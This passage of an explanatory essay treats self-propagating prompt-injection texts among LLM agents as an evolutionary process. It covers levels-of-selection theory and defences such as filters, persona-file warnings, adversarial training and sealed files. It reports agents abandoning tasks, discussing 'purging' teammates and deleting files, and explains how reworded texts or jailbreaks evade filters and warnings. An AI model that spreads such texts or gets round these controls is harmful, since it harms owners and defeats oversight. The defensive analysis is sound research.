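| Copies left by each other agent | 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.38 |
| Carriers a month later | 9.6 of 11.4 (84.2%) | 3.6 of 15.6 (23.1%) | 13.2 of 27 (48.9%) |

The note becomes more common in both teams, yet its overall share falls from 50% to 48.9%. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, and it happens because most carriers are in the team that leaves fewer copies.

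The between-team part depends on how each team differs from the overall average. Agents in the first team leave 1.14 copies on average, which is 0.21 below the overall 1.35, and the team's share of carriers is 0.3 above the overall 0.5. In the second team, the average number of copies is 0.21 above the overall figure and the share of carriers is 0.3 below. Multiplying the two differences gives −0.063 for each team, so the covariance between teams is −0.063. Dividing this by 1.35 gives a between-team part of −0.047.

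Within each team, carriers leave 0.3 more copies than the others. In the first team, the covariance is the share of carriers times the share of other agents times this difference, or 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.048. The second team has the same covariance. Dividing by 1.35 gives +0.036. The two parts add up to −0.011, which is the fall from 50% to 48.9%. The transmission term is zero because a copy has the note if and only if its parent did.

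The arithmetic doesn't prove that selection between teams worked against the note while selection within teams favoured it, although that may be true. *Evolution and the Levels of Selection*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a book by the philosopher Samir Okasha, explains that Okasha rejects this reading of the two parts. *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change* says more generally that any causal interpretation goes beyond the mathematics.

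A small change to the example shows why. Suppose carriers leave 1.2 copies and other agents 0.9 in both teams, so an agent's team has no effect on how many copies it leaves. The between-team part is now +0.026, only because the first team contains more carriers and carriers leave more copies. Anyone who used that part to measure selection between teams would find selection even though the teams have no effect.

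In the original example, teams do matter, but there are at least two possible reasons. The note might slow the whole team down, perhaps because agents spend time discussing it, so that the organisation makes fewer copies of every agent in a team with many carriers. Or the second team might have more work. The organisation could test these explanations by deleting the note from all the first team's files. If the number of carriers fully explains the difference between the teams, and each carrier does equal damage, the first team's agents should then leave 1.7 copies each. If the note didn't contribute to the difference, they should leave 0.9.

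### Whether there is one correct level

Philosophers disagree about whether the question of which level selection acts on has a single correct answer. *Pluralism, antirealism and the units of selection* summarises Kim Sterelny and Philip Kitcher's 1988 argument that there are several equally correct ways to model a case of selection. On this view, the choice between models is a convention, like the choice between miles and kilometres.

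In the last column of the table, which averages over both teams, a carrier leaves 1.32 copies and any other agent 1.38. These two averages are enough to predict the fall to 48.9%, without any reference to teams. A conventionalist can say that the note is at a slight disadvantage in its present environment, which includes the host's model, other instructions and teammates. Someone else can describe the same events as selection among hosts or as a contest between teams, and on the conventionalist view none of these descriptions is the only correct one.

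Elliott Sober, a philosopher, and David Sloan Wilson, a biologist, accept part of this. They agree that the choice between two equivalent models can be a matter of convention. But they regard whether selection took place among groups, individuals or genes as a matter of fact. Several of these processes may occur together. Sober and Wilson object to averaging over groups and then treating the result as evidence that selection acted only on individuals or genes, because the averages already include any effect of the groups.

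In *Why the Gene Will Not Return*, Lloyd (2005) also rejects several claims by Sterelny, Kitcher and their ally Ken Waters, including that there are no interactors and that the units of selection problem disappears once people accept that they can describe selection from the gene's point of view. The example gives Lloyd some support, because calculating the figures of 1.32 and 1.38 requires knowing how many carriers were in each team.

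For a self-propagating text, realists would look for the property that made the difference to copying. If a newcomer refuses a message because of its wording, selection acts on the text. If operators replace one model with another because it obeys such messages, selection acts among hosts. If a company closes a team because it has stopped working, the team is the interactor. Conventionalists could accept all these facts and still describe the three cases in terms of the text, treating the operators and the company as parts of its environment.

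The two sides would therefore predict the same result from deleting the note, provided the conventionalist's model included the note's effect on teammates. They disagree about whether the result would show that one description is right. The realists seem to have the better case about causes, since whether the first team does better without the note is a fact about the world. But the conventionalists are right that one can accept this fact without tallying results by team.

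On either view, 1.32 and 1.38 are not permanent properties of the note. If the organisation moved agents between the teams until each had five carriers, and carriers still left 0.3 more copies than their teammates, the note's share would rise from 50% to 55.6% in the next month. The wording, the models and the total number of copies would not change.

### Conflict between levels

Something can gain at one level of selection by doing damage at another. Cancer cells multiply faster than their neighbours, but they can kill the body they live in. Papadopoulos and colleagues describe earlier research on strings of text that make a model repeat them as soon as it reads them. The strings copied themselves effectively but left the agent unable to do anything else. Their advantage would last only until someone noticed that the agent had stopped working.

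In the coding teams, the text promoting AI supremacy had a similar effect on the group. Besides abandoning their tasks, infected agents running Gemini 3 Flash often discussed converting or "purging" teammates who hadn't adopted the idea. This could make the idea more common within the team while making the team useless to whoever set it up. But the experiment couldn't show selection between teams, because nobody copied the successful teams or shut down the others.

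Harmful texts generally spread less well, probably because developers had trained Haiku 4.5 to refuse recognisable harm. The model rejected openly harmful ideologies when it read them, before they had damaged a host or a team, which suggests that selection at a higher level was not holding them back. The training may reflect earlier selection among models, since developers and customers have reason to reject a model that does harmful things, but no such selection took place during the experiment.

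Haiku 4.5 did pass on the file-deleting text, whose harm it didn't recognise. In the experiment, the damage didn't slow the text's spread, because every infected agent could still meet newcomers. In ordinary use, an owner who found files missing would probably reset the agent, which would remove a host. Damage therefore limits a text's spread only if someone notices the damage and connects it with the agent in time.

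Selection between teams also requires some teams to have a larger share of carriers than others. When each team in the example has five carriers, the between-team part is zero, and the note becomes more common even if it slows everybody down. A text that wastes a little time in every team of an organisation could therefore persist longer than one that ruins a single team, because there is no healthier team to replace the affected ones.

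### Humans and AI as one unit

If selection between groups becomes strong enough, and the groups begin to reproduce, they may become individuals in their own right. Biologists call this a major evolutionary transition. Single cells became multicellular organisms this way, and two kinds of microbe merged into the more complex cell from which plants and animals descend. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, asks whether humans and AI could together become such an individual.

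Most known transitions joined lineages that had previously been independent. In an autogenic transition, by contrast, a lineage itself produces a new component that later becomes part of how the lineage reproduces. Most things a lineage produces never lead to such a transition. Duplicated genes remain parts of the organism, while tools and languages change how people live without becoming parts of a new individual. However, a few cancers in dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish have become separate lineages that pass from one animal to another. These cancers show that an organism can give rise to a new evolving population, in this case one that harms its hosts.

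Rainey's conditions are Lewontin's, applied to pairs or groups of humans and AI systems. These pairs or groups would have to differ, produce new ones, and pass on their differences. Even a person who can't work without an AI system is still a person using a tool unless something reproduces the two together.

Rainey considers three ways this might happen. In the first, AI systems persist and change without reproducing, but affect which people do well. Rainey thinks today's large language models broadly fit this description, and that such systems could make selection on the combination more likely without the combination itself having offspring. The description fits closed services better than open-weight models, which already have lines of descent.

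In the second, AI systems form evolving lineages of their own and enter lasting partnerships with people, as microbes and animals sometimes do. The two sides could still have different interests, so the partnership would need some way to keep those interests aligned. The experiments in which agents copied model weights show that the copying this requires is technically possible, but they involved no inherited improvement and no human partner.

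The third is Rainey's clearest candidate for an autogenic transition. Suppose institutions ensured that every child received an AI system derived from the ones its parents had used, with settings or information that reflected their use. This dependable rule for handing on the AI would be enough for the combination of person and AI to have parents and offspring, even if the AI never entered anyone's genes.

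The hard part of this proposal is heredity. If every child received the same standard assistant, families wouldn't differ in anything the assistant passed on. If the maker replaced the model every year, the model would change about 25 times before a child grew up and had children. Families would then have to pass on something that survived each replacement, such as their stored data, and that data would have to affect how well family members did.

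Companies might meet the conditions sooner, because they could reproduce without waiting for children to grow up. Rainey points out that businesses vary and compete but don't ordinarily reproduce. If a company's routines, knowledge and ways of making decisions were stored in an AI system, people could copy the system into a new setting, where it would recruit staff and produce a similar company. Market competition could then favour the combinations of staff and AI system that reproduced most reliably, and companies might choose and train staff partly for their willingness to follow the system.

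Rainey, who calls the analysis speculative, warns that people wouldn't necessarily control such a combination just because they had created the AI. When the two microbes merged, one gave rise to the cell's nucleus, while the other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes. Selection on a combination of humans and AI could likewise leave humans essential but subordinate.

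The charity's template still falls well short of Rainey's case. The two hundred organisations that downloaded it already existed and had their own staff and aims, so the template changed how they worked without making them the charity's offspring. It would come closer if people founded new charities around the template, those charities inherited most of their organisation from it, and the successful ones became the models for others.

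## Where control measures can act

Suppose agents are passing the river team's sign-off to each other in messages, and the charity wants to stop this. It could act on the text, the agents' tendency to pass it on, the files where they keep it, the links between agents, or the number of agents that can carry it. Which measures will work depends on what is spreading. A filter for the words "river team" works only if agents copy those words, and changing the model works only if the spread depends on the model.

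### The number to bring below one

These measures can be compared by their effect on the reproduction number, c × p, where c is the number of uninfected agents that a host meets and p is the chance that the host infects each one. A text tends to keep spreading if this number is above 1.

In the chain experiment by Papadopoulos and colleagues, hosts with a text in their persona file infected 55% of the newcomers they met. If such a host meets five newcomers, the reproduction number is 5 × 0.55, or 2.75. A control measure can end this spread if it prevents more than 64% of new infections (1 − 1/2.75). The charity could bring the chance of infection per contact (p) below 20%, or limit the number of new contacts per host (c) to one. It could also combine two weaker measures, since cutting p and c by 40% each lowers the reproduction number to 0.6 × 0.6 × 2.75, or 0.99.

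### Filtering the text

A filter for known wording treats the exact text as the replicator, which is correct for some texts. Agents in the chain mostly copied the action texts word for word, so a filter for one distinctive sentence would have caught most copies, even at late hops.

A filter for the original text fails when hosts reword what they pass on. One text on AI welfare had lost its stance on AI rights by the late hops but was still spreading, so a filter for that stance would have stopped finding it.

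A filter can also speed up the change. Suppose 1,000 messages carry a text, 950 in the original wording and 50 in altered wording, and a filter blocks 99% of the originals but none of the altered copies. On average, 9.5 originals and 50 altered copies get through, so the altered share rises from 5% to 84% in one step.

A broader filter catches more variants, but also more harmless messages. When Papadopoulos and colleagues searched Moltbook for attempts to start a mind virus, their keywords matched about 35,000 posts, and a language model judged only about 2,000 of these to be real attempts. The false matches were acceptable in that search because the model screened them out, but a filter that blocked every match would have stopped about 16 harmless posts for each suspicious one.

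Another option is to look for any request to pass a message on, however it is worded. This treats the request as the replicator, which fits the evidence better, because a text that loses its request stops spreading. But a model has to read each message to detect such requests, and that model is also open to prompt injection. The check would also flag the many legitimate forwarding requests that people send in offices.

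### Warning the host

A warning acts on the host. It assumes that agents can recognise a self-propagating text they have never seen before, whatever its subject.

Papadopoulos and colleagues added a short warning paragraph to the end of the newcomers' persona files. It said that some agents carried self-spreading ideas or goals, described the typical sign (a request to do something and then pass the request on to the next agent), and told the newcomers to refuse such requests. The researchers used the first version they generated. None of the four action texts spread among the warned agents.

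Those texts had not previously faced a warning, but the later search against warned agents running Claude Haiku 4.5 also failed. The model that wrote new versions was given full transcripts of the failures, which revealed the warning, yet most of its texts didn't persuade even the first newcomer. In a few cases, the newcomer carried out the action but refused to pass the text on. The most successful version infected a newcomer in about 5% of meetings. At that rate, a host would have to meet about 20 newcomers on average to infect one, and the text would still spread no further.

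The researchers think the warning works because later hosts won't pass on a text unless it contains a clear request to do so, which is exactly what the warning describes. They think Claude Sonnet 4.6 resists for the same reason, since it behaves as if the warning were always in its system prompt.

Warning only some agents can be enough to stop the spread. If warned agents never become infected, and hosts meet warned and unwarned agents at random, the reproduction number falls in proportion to the share of agents with the warning. With five contacts per host, the reproduction number drops below one when more than 64% of agents have the warning. Epidemiologists calculate vaccination thresholds the same way. The share needed could be lower, because many warned newcomers in the chain persuaded the infected agent to clean up its own file. It could be higher if unwarned agents mostly meet each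 other, for instance because one company runs them all.

The result comes from a search that tested only one model and one way of generating texts. The researchers accept that someone might get past the warning with a jailbreak, a text that leads a model to ignore its instructions or safety training. The warning was also in a file that agents could edit, so anything that replaced the file would remove the warning too. The partly conventional malware that the researchers tried on their imitation of Moltbook replaced the persona file without having to persuade the agent to rewrite it. A warning is therefore safer where neither the agent nor the programs it runs can change it. Even there, it might lead agents to refuse legitimate requests, such as one to pass on a corrected version of the charity's template.

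Other additions to the persona file were less useful than the warning. Some newcomers with a fully described personality, such as a pirate or a Zen master, still took up the action texts, so the warning must have protected agents through its content rather than just by filling the file.

### Training the host

Training can put resistance into the model's weights, so the agent's owner doesn't have to add anything. This assumes that susceptibility depends more on the model than on its instructions.

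OpenAI uses adversarial training, in which a model practises against attacks. The attacker, GPT-Red, learns at the same time as its targets. GPT-Red earns a reward when an injection succeeds, and the target earns one for resisting the injection and completing the user's task. The reward requires completing the task because a model could otherwise learn to resist injections by refusing to do anything.

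GPT-Red's goals now include self-copying, and CBINEWS quotes OpenAI as predicting that future models will better resist self-replicating injections because their training will have included them. The published results cover only ordinary prompt injection.

Those results are good but uneven. According to OpenAI's July post, one class of attacks that an early GPT-Red discovered worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol. In its paper on GPT-Red, OpenAI also tested GPT-5.6 on strong attacks, datasets and a whole field of work that the researchers had kept out of its training. The model resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the time. If every failure also produced a copy, each host would need between two and nine contacts to keep a text spreading. These tests were deliberately hard and left out the other safeguards of a finished product, so the results are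 closer to what a skilled attacker could achieve than to what happens in everyday use.

The paper calls robustness "far from solved" and mentions two gaps that matter for self-propagating text. GPT-Red has had less training on attacks that take several turns of conversation, while agents in the chain had ten turns each to persuade one another. The training also assumes that an attacker can't alter protected files such as AGENTS.md. A model trained this way may be poorly prepared for text already in its own instruction file, and most later hosts in the chain kept the text in such a file.

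### Keeping text out of the files that load

Measures on storage are based on the assumption that the important copy is the one in a file the scaffold loads at start-up. The chain experiment supports this assumption, since hosts with the text in other files infected only 17% of newcomers.

At 55%, a text needs 1/0.55, or about 1.8, contacts per host to grow. At 17%, it needs 1/0.17, or about 5.9.

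| Where hosts keep the text | Newcomers infected | Contacts needed for growth | Reproduction number with five contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in the persona file | 55% | 1.8 | 2.75 |
| 88% in the persona file, as in the experiment | 50% | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Half in the persona file | 36% | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| None in the persona file | 17% | 5.9 | 0.85 |

With five contacts per host, protecting every agent's persona file would end the spread, but protecting half of them would only slow it.

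The calculation assumes that contacts are independent, that every contact is with an uninfected agent, and that hosts keep the text for as long as they are meeting newcomers. It also applies rates from one artificial set-up to agents in general. The most doubtful assumption is that a text would spread as poorly when software kept it out of the loaded file as it did when agents chose to store it elsewhere, since those agents may have been less convinced by it. If the text spread better under software control, protecting the file would help less than the table suggests.

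In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang (2026) propose sealing the files that define an agent's identity and rules. The software blocks all changes to these files while the agent is running, and the owner updates them through a separate channel. The charity's staff could still add a sign-off to the instruction file, but the agent couldn't, no matter how persuasive a message it had read.

Sealing only the persona file would leave many other files open. In three agent frameworks, Zha and Wang found 31 files or similar stores that agents could write to and whose contents reached the model. Only five of these fed the system prompt. The others, such as lists of scheduled tasks, entered as part of the user's turn. Models followed injected instructions more often there, though the paper gives no rates for this comparison. This finding is compatible with the chain experiment, which compared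 a loaded file with files that the agent had to open itself. Together, the two studies are a reason to protect everything that the scaffold loads automatically.

The protection also has to cover changes made by other programs. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes how a tampered software library could write its own AGENTS.md file when a developer used the library with Codex, and how the agent then followed that file. A rule that blocked only the agent's own edits would not have prevented this. The case also shows that OpenAI's assumption about protected files can fail.

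### Untrusted text that comes back later

An agent with no writable files couldn't take notes, so it would be of little use for long tasks. Zha and Wang therefore also control what happens to text after the agent writes it.

In this design, the software labels anything the agent writes after reading outside material as untrusted. It won't load that text into a model that can still take high-risk actions, such as sending messages, running commands or changing stored instructions. Programs can still read a file containing untrusted text to check it, provided they don't show its contents to the model.

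In a two-stage memory, the agent's notes first go into a store that the scaffold doesn't load. An entry moves to the loaded store only if it has an approved format, comes from an allowed source, carries little authority and has an expiry date. The model can suggest entries but can't approve them. The charity's opening hours might qualify. "End every letter with thanks from the river team" would not, because it is a free-form instruction for future letters. Staff who wanted to keep it would have to add it to the sealed file themselves.

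An agent that answers emails has to read them, so some outside text can't be kept away from the model. A control measure can let the agent summarise or analyse an email it has read, but block its high-risk abilities until its context is cleared or something other than the model checks the content.

Zha and Wang prove that under these rules an attacker's text can't complete the cycle of being stored, read again and acted on. The software stops the model from reading the text if it returns from a file. When the text first arrives from outside, the model can read it, but the software blocks the risky action that would follow.

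The proof assumes that the software catches every relevant read and action, that labels last between sessions, that the starting point is clean, and that nothing inside the model can remove a label. It also assumes that risky actions are blocked, but the design lets a person approve them, so someone who approved the wrong message could restart the spread without contradicting the proof.

In tests on one framework, the defence stopped every attack the researchers had demonstrated. They report no success rates and don't yet give figures for delay. They say ordinary work continued, but the charity's agent would be a hard case because sending a message is a high-risk action. Staff might have to approve every reply to an outside email, and someone who approves hundreds of routine replies a week is likely to stop reading them closely.

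### Changing the links between hosts

Control measures on the links between systems don't change the text or the model. Using them assumes that a text's spread depends on which systems its hosts can reach, or on how its messages look when they arrive.

Labelling a message with its source may not be enough to stop it spreading. In the chain experiment, the software told each newcomer which agent had written a message, and the texts spread anyway. Infection rates fell substantially when the opening prompt described the set-up as a social network for agents. Some newcomers then objected that they couldn't check who was writing to them. The drop apparently came from the impression that the sender might be a stranger, so a label that called messages untrusted might also work. The evidence for such a label is indirect, because the social-network prompt also changed what the agents thought they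 were there to do.

Reducing connections lowers c directly, but an equal limit for all hosts would have to be very strict. At an infection rate of 55%, each host could have only one new contact, which few teams could accept. Contacts are usually uneven, though. Suppose nine hosts in ten have one new contact and the tenth has 20. The average is 2.9 contacts, and the reproduction number is about 1.6. Limiting only the busiest hosts to five contacts lowers the average to 1.4 and the reproduction number to 0.77. This assumes that busy hosts are no more likely than others to become infected, and limiting them matters even more if they are more likely.

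Cross reports similar advice from outside commentators, who suggest companies limit which agents have tools for writing and restrict the tools that send things out. An agent that only summarises incoming mail doesn't need access to the mailing list.

The shape of the network matters as well as the number of links. Adoption in the coding team was much lower when the first agent could reach only one teammate, who could then reach the other four, mainly because the text failed at the second step. If each step succeeded half the time, each of those four would become infected a quarter of the time instead of half. A resistant model in the connecting teammate's position would also protect all four. An organisation could therefore put its most resistant model where outside messages arrive.

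The experiment probably exaggerates the effect of the team's shape. The automated search developed the texts in the fully connected team, where a text could do well without being passed on by its recipients. When the researchers tested texts over two hops during the search, as they did for the chain, many of the resulting texts kept spreading for ten hops.

Some links between systems don't look like messages. Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that in current teams of agents, an attacker who controls one agent can often get into the computer that the others use. Restricting messages would do little in that case, and it wouldn't stop a person from giving Copilot an infected Word document as source material.

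### Reducing the supply of hosts

An owner can remove a host by restoring an infected agent's files to a clean version. Papadopoulos and colleagues warn that once a large share of agents carry a text, owners would have to reset most of them at about the same time, or the remaining hosts would reinfect the clean ones. Regular resets work better because they shorten the time each host has to spread the text. If a host meets one newcomer a day and infects 55% of them, the average host must last less than 1.8 days for the text to die out. Nightly restores would therefore be enough, provided the clean version doesn't contain the text. Adding the warning at the same time would make reinfection less likely.

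Replacing the model can remove many hosts at once if the text depends on particular weights, as the spiral personas seemed to depend on GPT-4o. OpenAI's measures affected those personas, although its stated concerns were flattery, false beliefs and emotional dependence, not the copying of seeds.

OpenAI trained GPT-5 and later versions to flatter users less and to avoid encouraging unfounded beliefs. It withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, but users complained and it restored the model for paying customers within days. In September, it began to route some sensitive messages in GPT-4o chats to other models, so the next reply could come from different weights even though the seed and chat history were the same. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026.

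None of this changed the seeds, which were still on the forums. Adele Lopez found that about half of the tracked accounts stopped posting spiral material after the August withdrawal, which suggests that the model mattered. But there was no comparison group, some users may have lost interest for other reasons, and the other half continued. Some seeds also worked on GPT-5, and similar personas appeared on other companies' models. Changing the model therefore seems to have reduced the number of suitable hosts without eliminating them.

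Even a partial reduction in how often a seed works could matter. Suppose later training cut a seed's success rate from 50% to 10%, and 30% of the people for whom it worked still reposted it. About 33 people would then have to try each posted seed (1 / (0.1 × 0.3)), instead of about seven, to keep the number of posts steady.

OpenAI could reroute chats and retire GPT-4o because the weights were on servers it controlled. A developer can't do this once it has published a model's weights. It can delete the weights from its own page and release a safer version, but people who downloaded the old version still have it and can fine-tune it or upload it elsewhere. IBM couldn't recall the 146 descendants of Granite 3.1 by removing the original. Each user decides whether to switch to the safer version, and someone attached to a persona has the least reason to switch.

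Warnings and sealed files can still protect agents that run old weights, as long as the owner wants that protection. If the owner wants the persona to spread, the remaining measures depend on other people. For example, a forum can limit repeated posts, and other owners can protect their agents that read those posts.

### Whether blocking one route favours another

Blocking one route may favour texts that use another. OpenAI's paper reports a similar pattern in separate experiments on the training method behind GPT-Red, with other models as attacker and target. The target learned to resist one strategy, the attacker's success rate dipped, and the attacker then moved on to new ones. In the chain, Claude Haiku 4.5's reluctance to change its persona file didn't stop the ideological texts, which spread through other files.

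Zha and Wang show the same problem with permissions in one framework. When they disabled messaging, an injected text could persist in the agent's files but not spread, and disabling file writing had the opposite effect. Disabling both prevented the text from persisting or spreading, but the agent could no longer do its ordinary work.

The text may spread poorly by the alternative route, however. If software kept it out of the persona file and each host met five newcomers, the reproduction number would be 0.85. One introduction would then reach an average of 1/(1 − 0.85), or about 6.7, hosts, including the first. That leaves few chances for a better-adapted version to appear before the text dies out. If each host met eight newcomers, the reproduction number would be 1.36, and selection would have much longer to favour versions that spread well from other files. The objection is therefore strongest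 when a measure slows the spread without bringing the reproduction number below one.

Combining several controls also works well against a person who keeps trying. That person can write a new version after each failure and doesn't need the old one to survive, but a version that gets past one control still has to get past the rest. This is why OpenAI combines adversarial training with other safeguards and live monitoring, and why Zha and Wang use several controls at once.

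How much the layers help depends on whether they fail together. Suppose the reproduction number is 2.75 with no defences and each of three layers lets 40% of copies through.

| How the layers fail | Copies that get through all three | Reproduction number |
|---|---|---|
| Independently of each other | 6.4% | 0.18 |
| Two always fail together | 16% | 0.44 |
| All three always fail together | 40% | 1.1 |

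Adversarial training and a warning in the system prompt both rely on the model's judgement, so one good jailbreak might defeat both. Ordinary software blocks changes to a sealed file regardless of the model's judgement, and a limit on outgoing messages doesn't depend on that judgement either. Combining the two kinds of measure is safer than adding a second warning.

Some layers also put conflicting pressures on a text. A filter for known wording favours versions whose wording changes, but rewording can remove the request to pass the text on. A warning favours versions with a less obvious request, which later hosts are less likely to act on. A text that adapts to one defence may therefore spread less well even where the other defences are missing.

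So far, this reasoning supports using layers more than experiments do. Zha and Wang tested their combined defence against attacks they already had, but didn't search for new texts that could defeat the whole combination. Papadopoulos and colleagues did run that kind of search against the warning.
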